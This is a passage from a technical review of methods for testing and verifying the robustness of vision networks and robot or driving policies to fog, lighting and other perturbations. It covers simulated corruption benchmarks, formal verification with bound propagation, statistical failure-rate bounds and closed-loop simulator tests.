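| B | 70 | 58 | 53 | −2 | +3 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 57 | −2 | −3 |
| D | 90 | 82 | 71 | +2 | +1 |

The raw scores in simulated and real fog have a correlation of 0.97, so a developer who picks the network with the best score in simulated fog will also get the best one in real fog. The effective robustness values in the last two columns have a correlation of exactly 0, which means that the scores in simulated fog add no information beyond the clean scores. The clean scores predict the scores in real fog slightly better than the simulated ones do, with a correlation of 0.98.

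Something similar probably happened in the ACDC study, which used raw scores and networks ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2022). *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that segmentation networks with better scores on clean images also tend to have better scores on corrupted ones. It does not test how well the clean Cityscapes scores alone predict the ACDC scores, so it is unclear how much the simulated corruptions contributed to the prediction.

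General quality cannot fully explain the study's results, because it would raise the correlations for snow, fog and brightness alike, and these were 0.867, 0.349 and 0.270 respectively. The match between a corruption and a real condition must also matter, and on average the 15 corruptions may match bad weather better than they match a new collection of ordinary photographs. Laugros and colleagues hoped to apply their method to segmentation, where natural test sets are especially expensive, and a test with adjusted scores on ACDC would help to separate these explanations.

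The two studies also used different kinds of networks. Taori and colleagues excluded the 78 standard networks from their correlations. Most of the remaining networks had undergone some attempt to improve their robustness, often by training on altered images. The ACDC study used ordinary segmentation networks trained only on clean street scenes. A simulated test may predict real performance fairly well among networks that have not been prepared for it, but much less well among those that have.

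A high correlation between simulated and real scores also does not show whether one network is safe in one condition. A correlation describes the order and spacing of scores, so it stays the same if every real score falls by another 15 points. If the threshold in the invented table were 75%, network D would pass in simulated fog with 82% and fail in real fog with 71%, despite the correlation of 0.97. The pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most 2% of people in fog, but its developer cannot tell from any of these studies whether a 2% miss rate in simulated fog means 2% or 6% in real fog.

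To test whether simulated fog affects a pedestrian detector as real fog does, a developer could record a busy crossing from a parked vehicle on a foggy morning, with a visibility meter beside it, then record the same crossing in clear weather and add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear frames. If the detector's miss rates on the real and simulated fog are close, the developer has some reason to trust the simulation at other crossings. The two recordings will show different people, so the comparison needs enough of them for differences in clothing and distance to average out.

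### Training on perturbations that resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the long-established precaution of excluding test corruptions from training is not enough. The training images can still resemble those corruptions. In one experiment, they trained networks on small images that they had shifted, rotated or otherwise distorted, sometimes overlaying several altered copies. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which was not used in training but looks much like several overlaid, shifted copies of an image. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline, but networks trained on colour changes did not.

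To compare training alterations with test corruptions, Mintun and colleagues represented each as a vector from the last hidden layer of a trained network. They then measured the distance between the average of each test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. This distance predicted the error well for 12 of 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The closest alteration matters more than the average one because a network needs few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was close to zero.

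Mintun and colleagues then built a second test set from ten corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, and adjusted their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
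| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (blends of several edited copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix both reduce error by about 9 points compared with ordinary training. On the dissimilar corruptions, the reduction is 5.3 points for AugMix but only 1.1 for Patch Gaussian, and the latter depends on two of the ten corruptions. Without those two, Patch Gaussian has an error of 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Five other networks that do not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent loss on the dissimilar corruptions, so difficulty alone does not explain the smaller reductions.

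Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain why earlier comparisons of simulated and real perturbations reached conflicting conclusions. Improvements on a simulated perturbation should carry over to a real one if the two are similar, but probably won't otherwise. They did not test this explanation on real perturbations, but it fits the difference between snow and fog in the ACDC study.

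Training on simulated fog may still help the pedestrian detector a great deal, even with a small share of such frames, if the simulated fog resembles real fog. But after such training, a good score on simulated fog is weak evidence of robustness to real fog. This is true even if the developer used a different program to make the test frames, because both programs fade distant objects towards grey. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions like data, with one group for development and a dissimilar group for the final test. For the pedestrian detector, a small set of real foggy frames kept out of training would be a better final test.

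### Forecasting the failures of robots

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) forecasts how often a robot arm will succeed at picking up objects from a table under each changed condition, then measures the success rate on real hardware. It tests two control networks, or policies, which learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations under fixed lighting on a pink background. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in these normal conditions.

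The researchers took camera images from the start of normal attempts and used an image generator to edit them according to written instructions, for instance to add a person near the table or turn the light blue. The generator made four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected them all. The forecast did not require the robot to move. For every edited image, the software measured how far the policy's internal representation was from those of the most similar training images. It flagged the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeded a threshold, which the researchers had set so that the share of normal images flagged matched the known failure rate of about 35%. The forecast for a condition was then

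predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 trials on the real robot under 12 conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For the first policy, the method correctly predicted that a change in table height would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby would. In the trials, changing the height by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

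Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of their measurements, since each condition had only about 20 trials per policy. This is somewhat generous, because with 20 trials, perfect forecasts would differ from the measured rates by at most about 9 points on average. The 19-point error is about twice that, while the 10-point error is close to the best result the experiment could have shown.

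Better image editing might not have helped. When the researchers ran the anomaly detector on real images of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the errors were 20 and 21 points. This test was noisier because it used only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones, but it suggests that the step from anomaly to failure causes much of the error. The editing also left shadows unchanged when it changed the lighting, and it could give an added object a different shape in the images from each of two cameras. The method also cannot predict the effect of changes that images don't show, such as an object's extra weight.

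An error of 10 points is far too large to check a threshold of 2% or 4%, but the forecasts were good enough to choose which conditions to work on. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts and used them to train the first policy further. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. The policy also improved under other light and background colours for which the team had collected no new demonstrations.

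### Testing robots in generated video

An anomaly score predicts failure indirectly, because the policy never has to complete the task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the policy inside a generated video. Google DeepMind further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The model takes the first images from a robot's four cameras and the movements that the policy chooses, and generates what the cameras would see next. The test is closed-loop because the policy responds to these new images. Each run lasts eight seconds, after which a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

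The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. Some of the 80 combinations of scene and instruction included perturbations of the text, such as "brwn bar" for "brown bar" or an instruction in Spanish. In conditions similar to the training data, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

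The team then edited the first image to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replace the object that the robot had to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractions would lower the success rate least and new objects would lower it most, with new backgrounds in between. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

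They also report a rank violation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a perfect ranking. For each condition, they find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all conditions. With four conditions, a single swapped pair whose real success rates differ by 12 points would give 0.06.

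Four conditions are very few for a correlation, since two unrelated sets of four numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.86, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The results for separate policies provide more support, because the simulator also ranked five versions of the policy well under changed backgrounds and distractions. With new objects, all five did so badly that there was little difference between them to rank. Choromanski and colleagues do not give an average prediction error, so it is unclear whether the video model predicts success rates more accurately than the anomaly detector did. The video model's predictions were too low even under changed conditions, so a developer should use them to compare conditions or policies, and measure the actual success rate on a robot.

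The video model is also weak at simulating contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Counting that run as a failure would attribute the simulator's error to the policy.

These errors matter less when engineers are looking for dangerous failures, because they can check each failure directly. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with real props, the robot did the same things. A single real trial is enough to confirm that such a failure can happen, but not that a policy is safe, even if the policy behaved safely in a thousand generated videos.

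## Mathematical proofs and statistical bounds

Even after a thousand safe runs, a policy may still fail at a perturbation strength that nobody tried, or fail too rarely for those runs to have shown it. A mathematical proof can rule out failure at untested strengths within a stated set because it covers every perturbation in that set. For rare failures, statistical methods can use the number of runs without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

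### Local and global properties

ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of property that a developer might try to prove. A local property concerns one sample input and altered versions of it. For example, if a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, the property might be that it gives the same label to every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. A global property concerns all possible inputs, and developers can state one when the inputs are meaningful quantities, as in a system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

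A global property of the pedestrian detector would have to cover every image of a street with a pedestrian in it, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. The developer can therefore prove only local properties, and a proof for one frame does not apply to the next.

Some local properties are more lenient than others. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that rates a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A developer who can tolerate some confusion between neighbouring ratings may only need a proof that no small change turns "fast" into "slow". To cover larger regions, they also describe grouping similar inputs that share a label and verifying a region around the centre of each group.

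### A proof by hand

Suppose a network has only two inputs, the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, p₁ = 0.3, and of the wall behind it, p₂ = 0.7, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It calculates

h₁ = max(0, p₂ − p₁),
h₂ = max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1),
y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1,

and reports a pedestrian if y is positive. The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks. For the original image, y = 0.4 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.3.

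Now suppose a change in the light adds the same amount b to both pixels, where b is between −0.1 and 0.1. To find out whether y stays positive, a verifier can propagate ranges through the network one layer at a time. The coat's brightness is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the wall's is between 0.6 and 0.8, so h₁ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. Therefore y is at least 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1.

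That result is inconclusive. The lower limit is negative, but no image in the range has y = −0.1, because h₁ is smallest when the wall's brightness is 0.6 and h₂ is largest when it is 0.8. The method does not account for both values depending on the same wall.

A better method keeps b in the calculation. The two pixels change together, so p₂ − p₁ is always 0.4, and p₁ + p₂ − 1 is 2b. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the straight line b + 0.1 is never below max(0, 2b), so

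y ≥ 0.4 − (b + 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.2 − b ≥ 0.1.

This proves that the network reports the pedestrian at every brightness in the range, including untested ones. The central step of CROWN, a widely used method, is to replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Another remedy is to cut the range of b into pieces. With four equal pieces, even the cruder method gives a lower limit of 0.05, which also proves this.

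If b can be as high as 0.2, the property is false. At b = 0.2, the contrast between coat and wall is still 0.4, but y = 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1. This is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that one image.

In a network with many thousands of ReLUs, the small errors from the straight lines add up, and the problem can require splitting into too many pieces to check in the time available. This is why Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with repeated splitting on a graphics processor. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an unanswered question, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

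Many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network's output can fall just above a limit in one program and just below it in another. Ladner and colleagues therefore do not count a counterexample as refuting another tool's proof if the counterexample's output satisfies the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Because of rounding, a proof about the original pedestrian detector may not hold for a lower-precision version on the vehicle's computer.

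### From pixels to physical parameters

Verification research has mostly used the formulation ‖x − x′‖ < δ, often with a separate limit on how much each pixel may change. This models fog poorly. In the earlier example, fog at the visibility limit raised the coat's brightness from 40 to 112 and the wall's from 120 to 156. A pixel-wise bound that includes the foggy image must let every pixel change by 72, so it also includes an image in which the coat and the wall both have a brightness of 80 and the pedestrian has disappeared. A verifier would find a counterexample, but the developer would learn nothing from it about fog. A proof might succeed with a much smaller bound, but it would not cover the fog.

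Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, address this by describing the perturbation with one physical parameter. For haze of colour C, every pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). This is the fog formula for a scene in which everything is equally far away. For a person 40 m from the camera, the 200 m visibility limit corresponds to ε = 0.45. DeepCert also has formulas for contrast and for blur, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours.

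To prove robustness to haze, the software uses a verifier called Marabou to search for a haze level ε between 0 and p at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If none exists, the network is correct at every haze level up to p. The software then tries a higher or lower p, halving the remaining interval each time, until it has located the limit closely enough.

Paterson and colleagues tried this on two small networks that read speed-limit signs, using 30 images of one type of sign. The table shows the limits for three of those images. The pixel limit is the smallest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that produces an error when each pixel can change separately.

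| Image | Pixel limit, network 1A | Pixel limit, network 1B | Haze limit, 1A | Haze limit, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

For image 4, network 1B has the higher pixel limit, but 1A withstands more haze. For image 114, both networks have the same pixel limit, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. A pixel limit of 0.002 is about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so it is almost no help in judging robustness to weather.

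For all 30 images, the proofs gave the same haze limits as quick tests at individual haze levels, so the two networks had no hidden failures on these images in haze lighter than those limits. The two networks were the least accurate of the six in the study, at 82% and 85% on clean images. The most accurate network, at 99%, was tested without proofs.

In those tests, two of the networks seemed almost immune to haze on one type of sign because they gave a blank image the same label. A verifier could correctly prove that such a network is stable at every haze level up to 1, even though the sign is no longer readable at the upper end. The developer therefore has to base the upper haze limit on the operating domain or on what people can still recognise.

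Blur is harder to verify because its weights change in a more complicated way with its width. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, engineers trained a second network to imitate the manufacturer's blur formula and placed it in front of the detector. This left only four numbers to vary during verification: two offsets, the width of the blur and the intensity of the target. The proof applies to the imitation, but the engineers consider its difference from the formula negligible compared with the sensor's noise. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also replaces pixel-wise bounds, using geometric changes to what a controller's camera sees.

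### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this idea to networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. They used a highway and an urban arterial road in the CARLA simulator, at a constant 20 mph. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Because bound propagation takes more computation for larger networks, they kept the networks small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

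At regular positions along each road, they rendered a clear image and an image in, for example, fog from exactly the same camera position. They then considered every blend of the two,

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number per position. For each position, CROWN calculated how far the blend could move the steering from its value on the clear image. The researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces because, with four, one bound exceeded the tolerance by 7%.

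The tolerance is based on the lane width, which leaves the car 0.67 m to spare on either side. A steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up this margin in 1.85 seconds, so Ghalan and colleagues required the change in steering, averaged over the lap, to stay within 0.84 degrees for any combination of strengths along the road. They then compared the verification results with laps in the simulator.

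| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

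The verifier proved the property in 5 of the 12 cases, and the car stayed in its lane in all 5. The car left its lane in 5 of the other 7. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose 1.85 seconds by observing when the car began to leave its lane on that road. But the highway verdicts would be the same over a fairly wide range of values, and they did not adjust this figure for the arterial road.

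In the two cases where the car stayed in its lane without a proof, no verifier could have proved the property, however tight its bounds. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths, different at each position, that raised the average steering change to about 1.2 times the tolerance. But these combinations require fog or darkness to vary along the road so that it always pushes the steering in the same direction. The simulator never produces this, and real weather probably wouldn't either.

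In another respect, the property is too weak, because it limits only the average steering error. On the arterial road, the verifier checked 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering were wrong by nine times the tolerance at 13 consecutive positions and unaffected elsewhere, the average would still be within the limit, even though the car would have steered badly for about 20 seconds. The researchers had first tried judging each lap by its worst single position, but this rejected networks that drove well.

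The property also concerns only the change from the clear image, so it does not cover any error the network already makes in clear conditions. On the arterial road, the property was proved only for low sun, where the car drifted 0.67 m from the centre of the lane, using all the room it had. At night, where there was no proof, it drifted only 0.30 m.

The study's title refers to failures at strengths between those that engineers test. For the arterial network trained only on clear images, the average steering change was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so the network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. The average peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% of full fog, and at 1.87 times at 60% of full low sun. Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but the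 car drove those laps at full strength, where the average was within the tolerance. More likely, the averaged criterion missed whatever went wrong at full strength. The intermediate strengths may well be dangerous too, but the researchers have not yet driven the car at them.

A blend also only approximates thinner fog. Mixing a clear image with one at 200 m visibility, at s = 0.57, gives a person at 40 m the same contrast as real fog with 400 m visibility. But an object at 100 m keeps 55% of its contrast in the blend and 47% in the real fog. The approximation is worse for night, because a half-strength blend of a sunlit road and a road lit by headlights does not look like dusk.

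### Clean runs and the 3/n rule

Statistical bounds do not require access to the inside of the network, so they also work for large networks and for products whose suppliers keep the details secret. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

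After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such series would be free of failures.

For the pedestrian detector's 2% threshold in fog, 149 detections without a miss are enough. But a detector that misses 1% of people, well within the threshold, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. If the developer plans to allow one miss, the test needs 236 cases.

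The rule applies only to independent draws from the conditions in which the system will work. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they all show the same street in the same weather. If a drop on the windscreen typically affects ten frames in a row, the 3,000 frames may count as only about 300 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1%. Summer recordings provide no limit for November.

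For rare conditions, a random sample gives only a weak limit. If rain with low sun makes up 1% of appearances, only about 30 of 3,000 clean appearances include it, so the upper limit for that condition is about 10%. The developer needs a separate sample to check the 4% threshold for drops and glare together.

### Robustness as a probability

Between a proof for every perturbation and an average over random tests, there is an intermediate property called probabilistic robustness. An input has it if the network is wrong on at most a small share κ of its perturbed versions,

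P(h(x′) ≠ y) ≤ κ,

where h(x′) is the network's answer for a randomly perturbed version of x and y is the correct one. A developer can test this for one frame by drawing random perturbations. With κ = 1%, it takes about 300 draws without an error to establish the property with 95% confidence.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that this definition makes networks difficult to compare, because the result depends on κ and on the significance level of the test, α. They instead propose a single number, tower robustness, which is the probability that the network is correct on a random perturbation of a random input. The name comes from the tower law, under which averaging over the perturbations of each input and then over the inputs gives the overall average.

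Tower robustness is easy to interpret, but it does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses the same 5% of people in every fog the domain allows and always finds the rest, while another misses each person in 5% of random fogs. Both have a tower robustness of 95%. The second detector may find a missed person in the next frame, because the image changes slightly, but the first will probably keep missing that person until the vehicle is much closer. Probabilistic robustness with κ = 10% distinguishes the two, since it holds for 95% of inputs with the first detector and for all inputs with the second.

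Mu and Lim calculate lower and upper limits on tower robustness from the share of inputs that pass the test for probabilistic robustness. They applied the method to six networks for each of two image collections, making small random changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best network had a lower limit of just over 90.6%.

The limits can be very loose. With the paper's default settings of κ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, even a network that passed on every image would get a lower limit of only 74%, so the 90.6% must come from stricter settings. A simpler method would be to perturb each of 10,000 test images once and count the errors. If there were 500 errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 5.4%, so the lower limit on tower robustness would be about 94.6%. This method doesn't require choosing κ or α.

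Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that also works for networks whose output is a number. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, calculate the network's mean squared error over the test set, and repeat this many times. The measure, θ, is the value the error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. They scale the noise to σ times each input's standard deviation, and plot the ratio of θ to the error without noise as a robustness curve.

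They tested this on five small networks. Noise of σ = 0.05 doubled the error of a network that predicts cancer death rates from the year. The error doubled at σ = 0.15 for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and at σ = 0.30 for one that diagnoses breast cancer. The error of a network that diagnoses heart disease had not quite doubled even at σ = 1. A developer who knows how noisy a sensor is can look up the expected increase in error on a curve of error against noise.

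Levene and Harris also rank the five networks with an index that uses only the shape of each curve, not its height. Here the cancer death network comes first and the heart disease network fourth, almost the reverse of the order above. The curve for cancer deaths scores high because it rises late relative to its own maximum, although that maximum is about 240 times the original error. The original curves are more useful for deciding how much noise a system can tolerate. The 95% also covers only the random noise, not the differences between new patients and those in the test set, so θ is not an upper limit on the error in a hospital.

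### Certified operating domains

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical bounds to map the conditions in which a control policy is reliable enough. It considers a buyer who receives a policy from a supplier and can only send it sensor readings and observe its actions. The buyer runs the policy in simulation with different amounts of noise in the readings and in the actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds a safety budget or does not complete the task, so a policy cannot appear safe merely because its episodes end early.

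For each noise setting, they ran 10,000 episodes and calculated a Clopper–Pearson limit, which extends the 3/n rule to any number of failures. They certified a setting if the upper limit on the failure rate was at most 5%. The certified settings together form the policy's operational design domain.

They tested 12 policies from four training methods and three simulated tasks. Without noise, only two met the requirement. The table shows results for one of those two, which steers a simple robot past hazards to a goal.

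| Noise in actions | Noise in sensor readings | Observed failures | Upper limit | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.9% | 3.3% | Yes |
| 10% | None | 3.0% | 3.4% | Yes |
| None | 5% | 38.9% | 40.0% | No |
| 10% | 10% | 68.2% | 69.2% | No |

A buyer now knows that the policy can cope with imprecise motors but needs very accurate sensors. The domain could be narrower than the table suggests, because GS and colleagues did not test random sensor noise between 0 and 5%. The failure rate may pass the 5% threshold at a noise level of 1% or at 4%. Sampling at fixed settings leaves gaps between them, similar to those that bound propagation can close for a small network.

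The percentages also depend on how the tester defines them, so a buyer who reads "robust to 6%" needs to know what the 6% refers to. In a separate experiment, the same policy kept its certificate when a bounded attack of size 0.06 altered both the readings and the actions. Oddly, random noise of 0.05 did much more harm, probably because the researchers scaled the noise, but not the attack, to the full range of each sensor.

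Testing nine settings per policy requires a correction for repeated testing. If all nine had true failure rates right at the threshold and each test had 90% confidence, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 61%. GS and colleagues therefore raise the confidence required for each setting to about 99%, so that the certified region as a whole has 90% confidence.

Results close to the threshold still depend on chance. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes without noise, which gave an upper limit of 5.10%, too high for a certificate. With 10% noise in its actions, it failed in 4.35% of episodes, and the limit of 4.84% was low enough. Noise probably does not help the car, so the difference is most likely luck. The lack of a certificate means only that the tests did not show the failure rate to be low enough. GS and colleagues calculate that, for a 5% threshold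 and 90% confidence in a single setting, 45 episodes are enough if none fail, but 2,275 are needed if 100 fail.

### Combining proofs with random samples

The developer of the pedestrian detector can use a random sample to extend local proofs to new frames. In an invented example, the developer draws 500 independent frames from suitable recordings, each with a pedestrian within 40 m. For each frame, a verifier checks whether the detector finds the pedestrian in uniform fog at every visibility of 200 m or more. It proves the property for 440 frames, finds a counterexample for 10, and reaches no result for 50.

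Between 2% and 12% of the sampled frames therefore have some permitted fog level at which the detector fails. If the developer counts the undecided frames as failures, the 95% upper limit for new frames is about 15%. Mu and Lim suggest using random perturbations for inputs that a verifier cannot decide. Testing the 50 undecided frames at many random fog levels could lower that limit considerably, but for those frames the claim would then cover nearly every fog level instead of every one.

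The result still depends on the fog model. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the standard fog formula for their steering networks, and it reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness on the road. But the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so the researchers abandoned it. A proof based on the formula would have been mathematically correct but misleading about how the car drives in the simulator's fog, let alone in real fog. The researchers also left out rain, because the simulator draws it differently from moment to moment, and a blend of two fixed images cannot represent that.

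The 15% figure also applies only to streets like those in the sample. The verifier altered only the fog, so the proof does not cover other changes, such as a wet leaf on the windscreen.

Proving that the vehicle never hits anyone would involve a different kind of property, which ISO/IEC calls "reachability". The developer would also need a model of how each action changes what happens next, including how the brakes respond and what the pedestrian does.

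## Closed-loop tests in simulation and on a vehicle

Developers rarely have such a model in a form a verifier can use, so they more often run closed-loop tests, in simulation or on a real machine. If a car steers too far left, its camera records the road from further left, and the network may correct the error or add to it.

Two steering networks that are both wrong by 1 degree in every frame of a recorded drive have the same squared error, even if one always steers too far left and the other alternates between left and right. In a car with 2.8 m between its axles, a steady error of 1 degree at the front wheels shifts the car sideways by 0.3 m over 10 m and by 1.2 m over 20 m unless the network corrects it, whereas the alternating error barely moves the car off its line.

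*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two networks with the same offline error could drive very differently. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the study compared 45 networks, and the correlation between mean squared error and success in closed-loop driving was only 0.39. The correlation was above 0.6 with mean absolute error, which gives less weight to rare large mistakes.

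The choice of offline measure still matters for newer systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight such systems. The distance between the planned path and the recorded one had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving scores. With so few systems, that is compatible with no relationship. A score that also accounts for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90.

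Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) write in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that developers usually test a network offline immediately after training, and in closed loop once it is part of an application. Developers would like to use the offline results to choose which perturbations to test in closed loop, so it matters whether a perturbation that does little harm offline also does little harm on the road.

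### Image perturbations in two driving simulators

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) searched the literature and found 2,943 papers. They read the highest-ranked papers first, stopped when ten in a row added nothing new, and collected 38 types of perturbation. They tested 32 of these, leaving out types that made the scene undrivable even for a person, such as an upside-down image, and one that took too long to compute. To set the strongest level of each perturbation, they increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step.

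The closed-loop tests used DAVE-2, a small network that controls steering and speed from a camera image. The researchers trained one version in the Udacity simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator. Without perturbations, both versions completed all ten test roads. The researchers then tested each perturbation in 50 runs per simulator, one for each road at each of five levels.

| Perturbation | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
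|---|---|---|
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise | 96% | 100% |

A developer would work on snow if they had only the first simulator and on contrast if they had only the second. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each simulator models the car's movement. They may be right, but the scenery and the trained networks also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

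All 27 failures under increased saturation in Donkey Car were time-outs. The car stayed on the road but did not finish within 200 seconds, so a test that counted only road departures would have recorded no failures. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop driving benchmark. The score mostly measured how long a vehicle stood still, and its correlation with standstill time was 0.97 across eight driving models.

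The 2025 benchmark also tests SegFormer, a segmentation network, offline. Impulse noise reduced its IoU from 0.66 to 0.41, while snow reduced it only to 0.64. In Udacity, snow impaired driving more than impulse noise did. This difference is weak evidence of a gap between offline and closed-loop results, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks.

To collect retraining data, the researchers drove the Udacity version of DAVE-2 on new roads with perturbed images, while a conventional controller that knew the route supplied the correct commands. They then retrained the network on these data and tested it in weather generated by the simulator. The share of roads it completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because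 the results table lists only seven failures under a dark sky before retraining and the other rows imply 14 roads.

Success in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on new roads. Retraining a network on the same roads without perturbations would have shown how much. The retrained network steered less smoothly in most conditions.

### Robot arms with a moved camera

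*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests of ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The tests changed one thing at a time in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives success rates for three of the models.

| Model | Original | Different lighting | Camera moved | Different starting pose |
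|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but only some of them are. The camera could move to twice its original distance or by up to 75 degrees around the scene, and few operators would expect a robot to cope with that. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of trials when the main camera moved.

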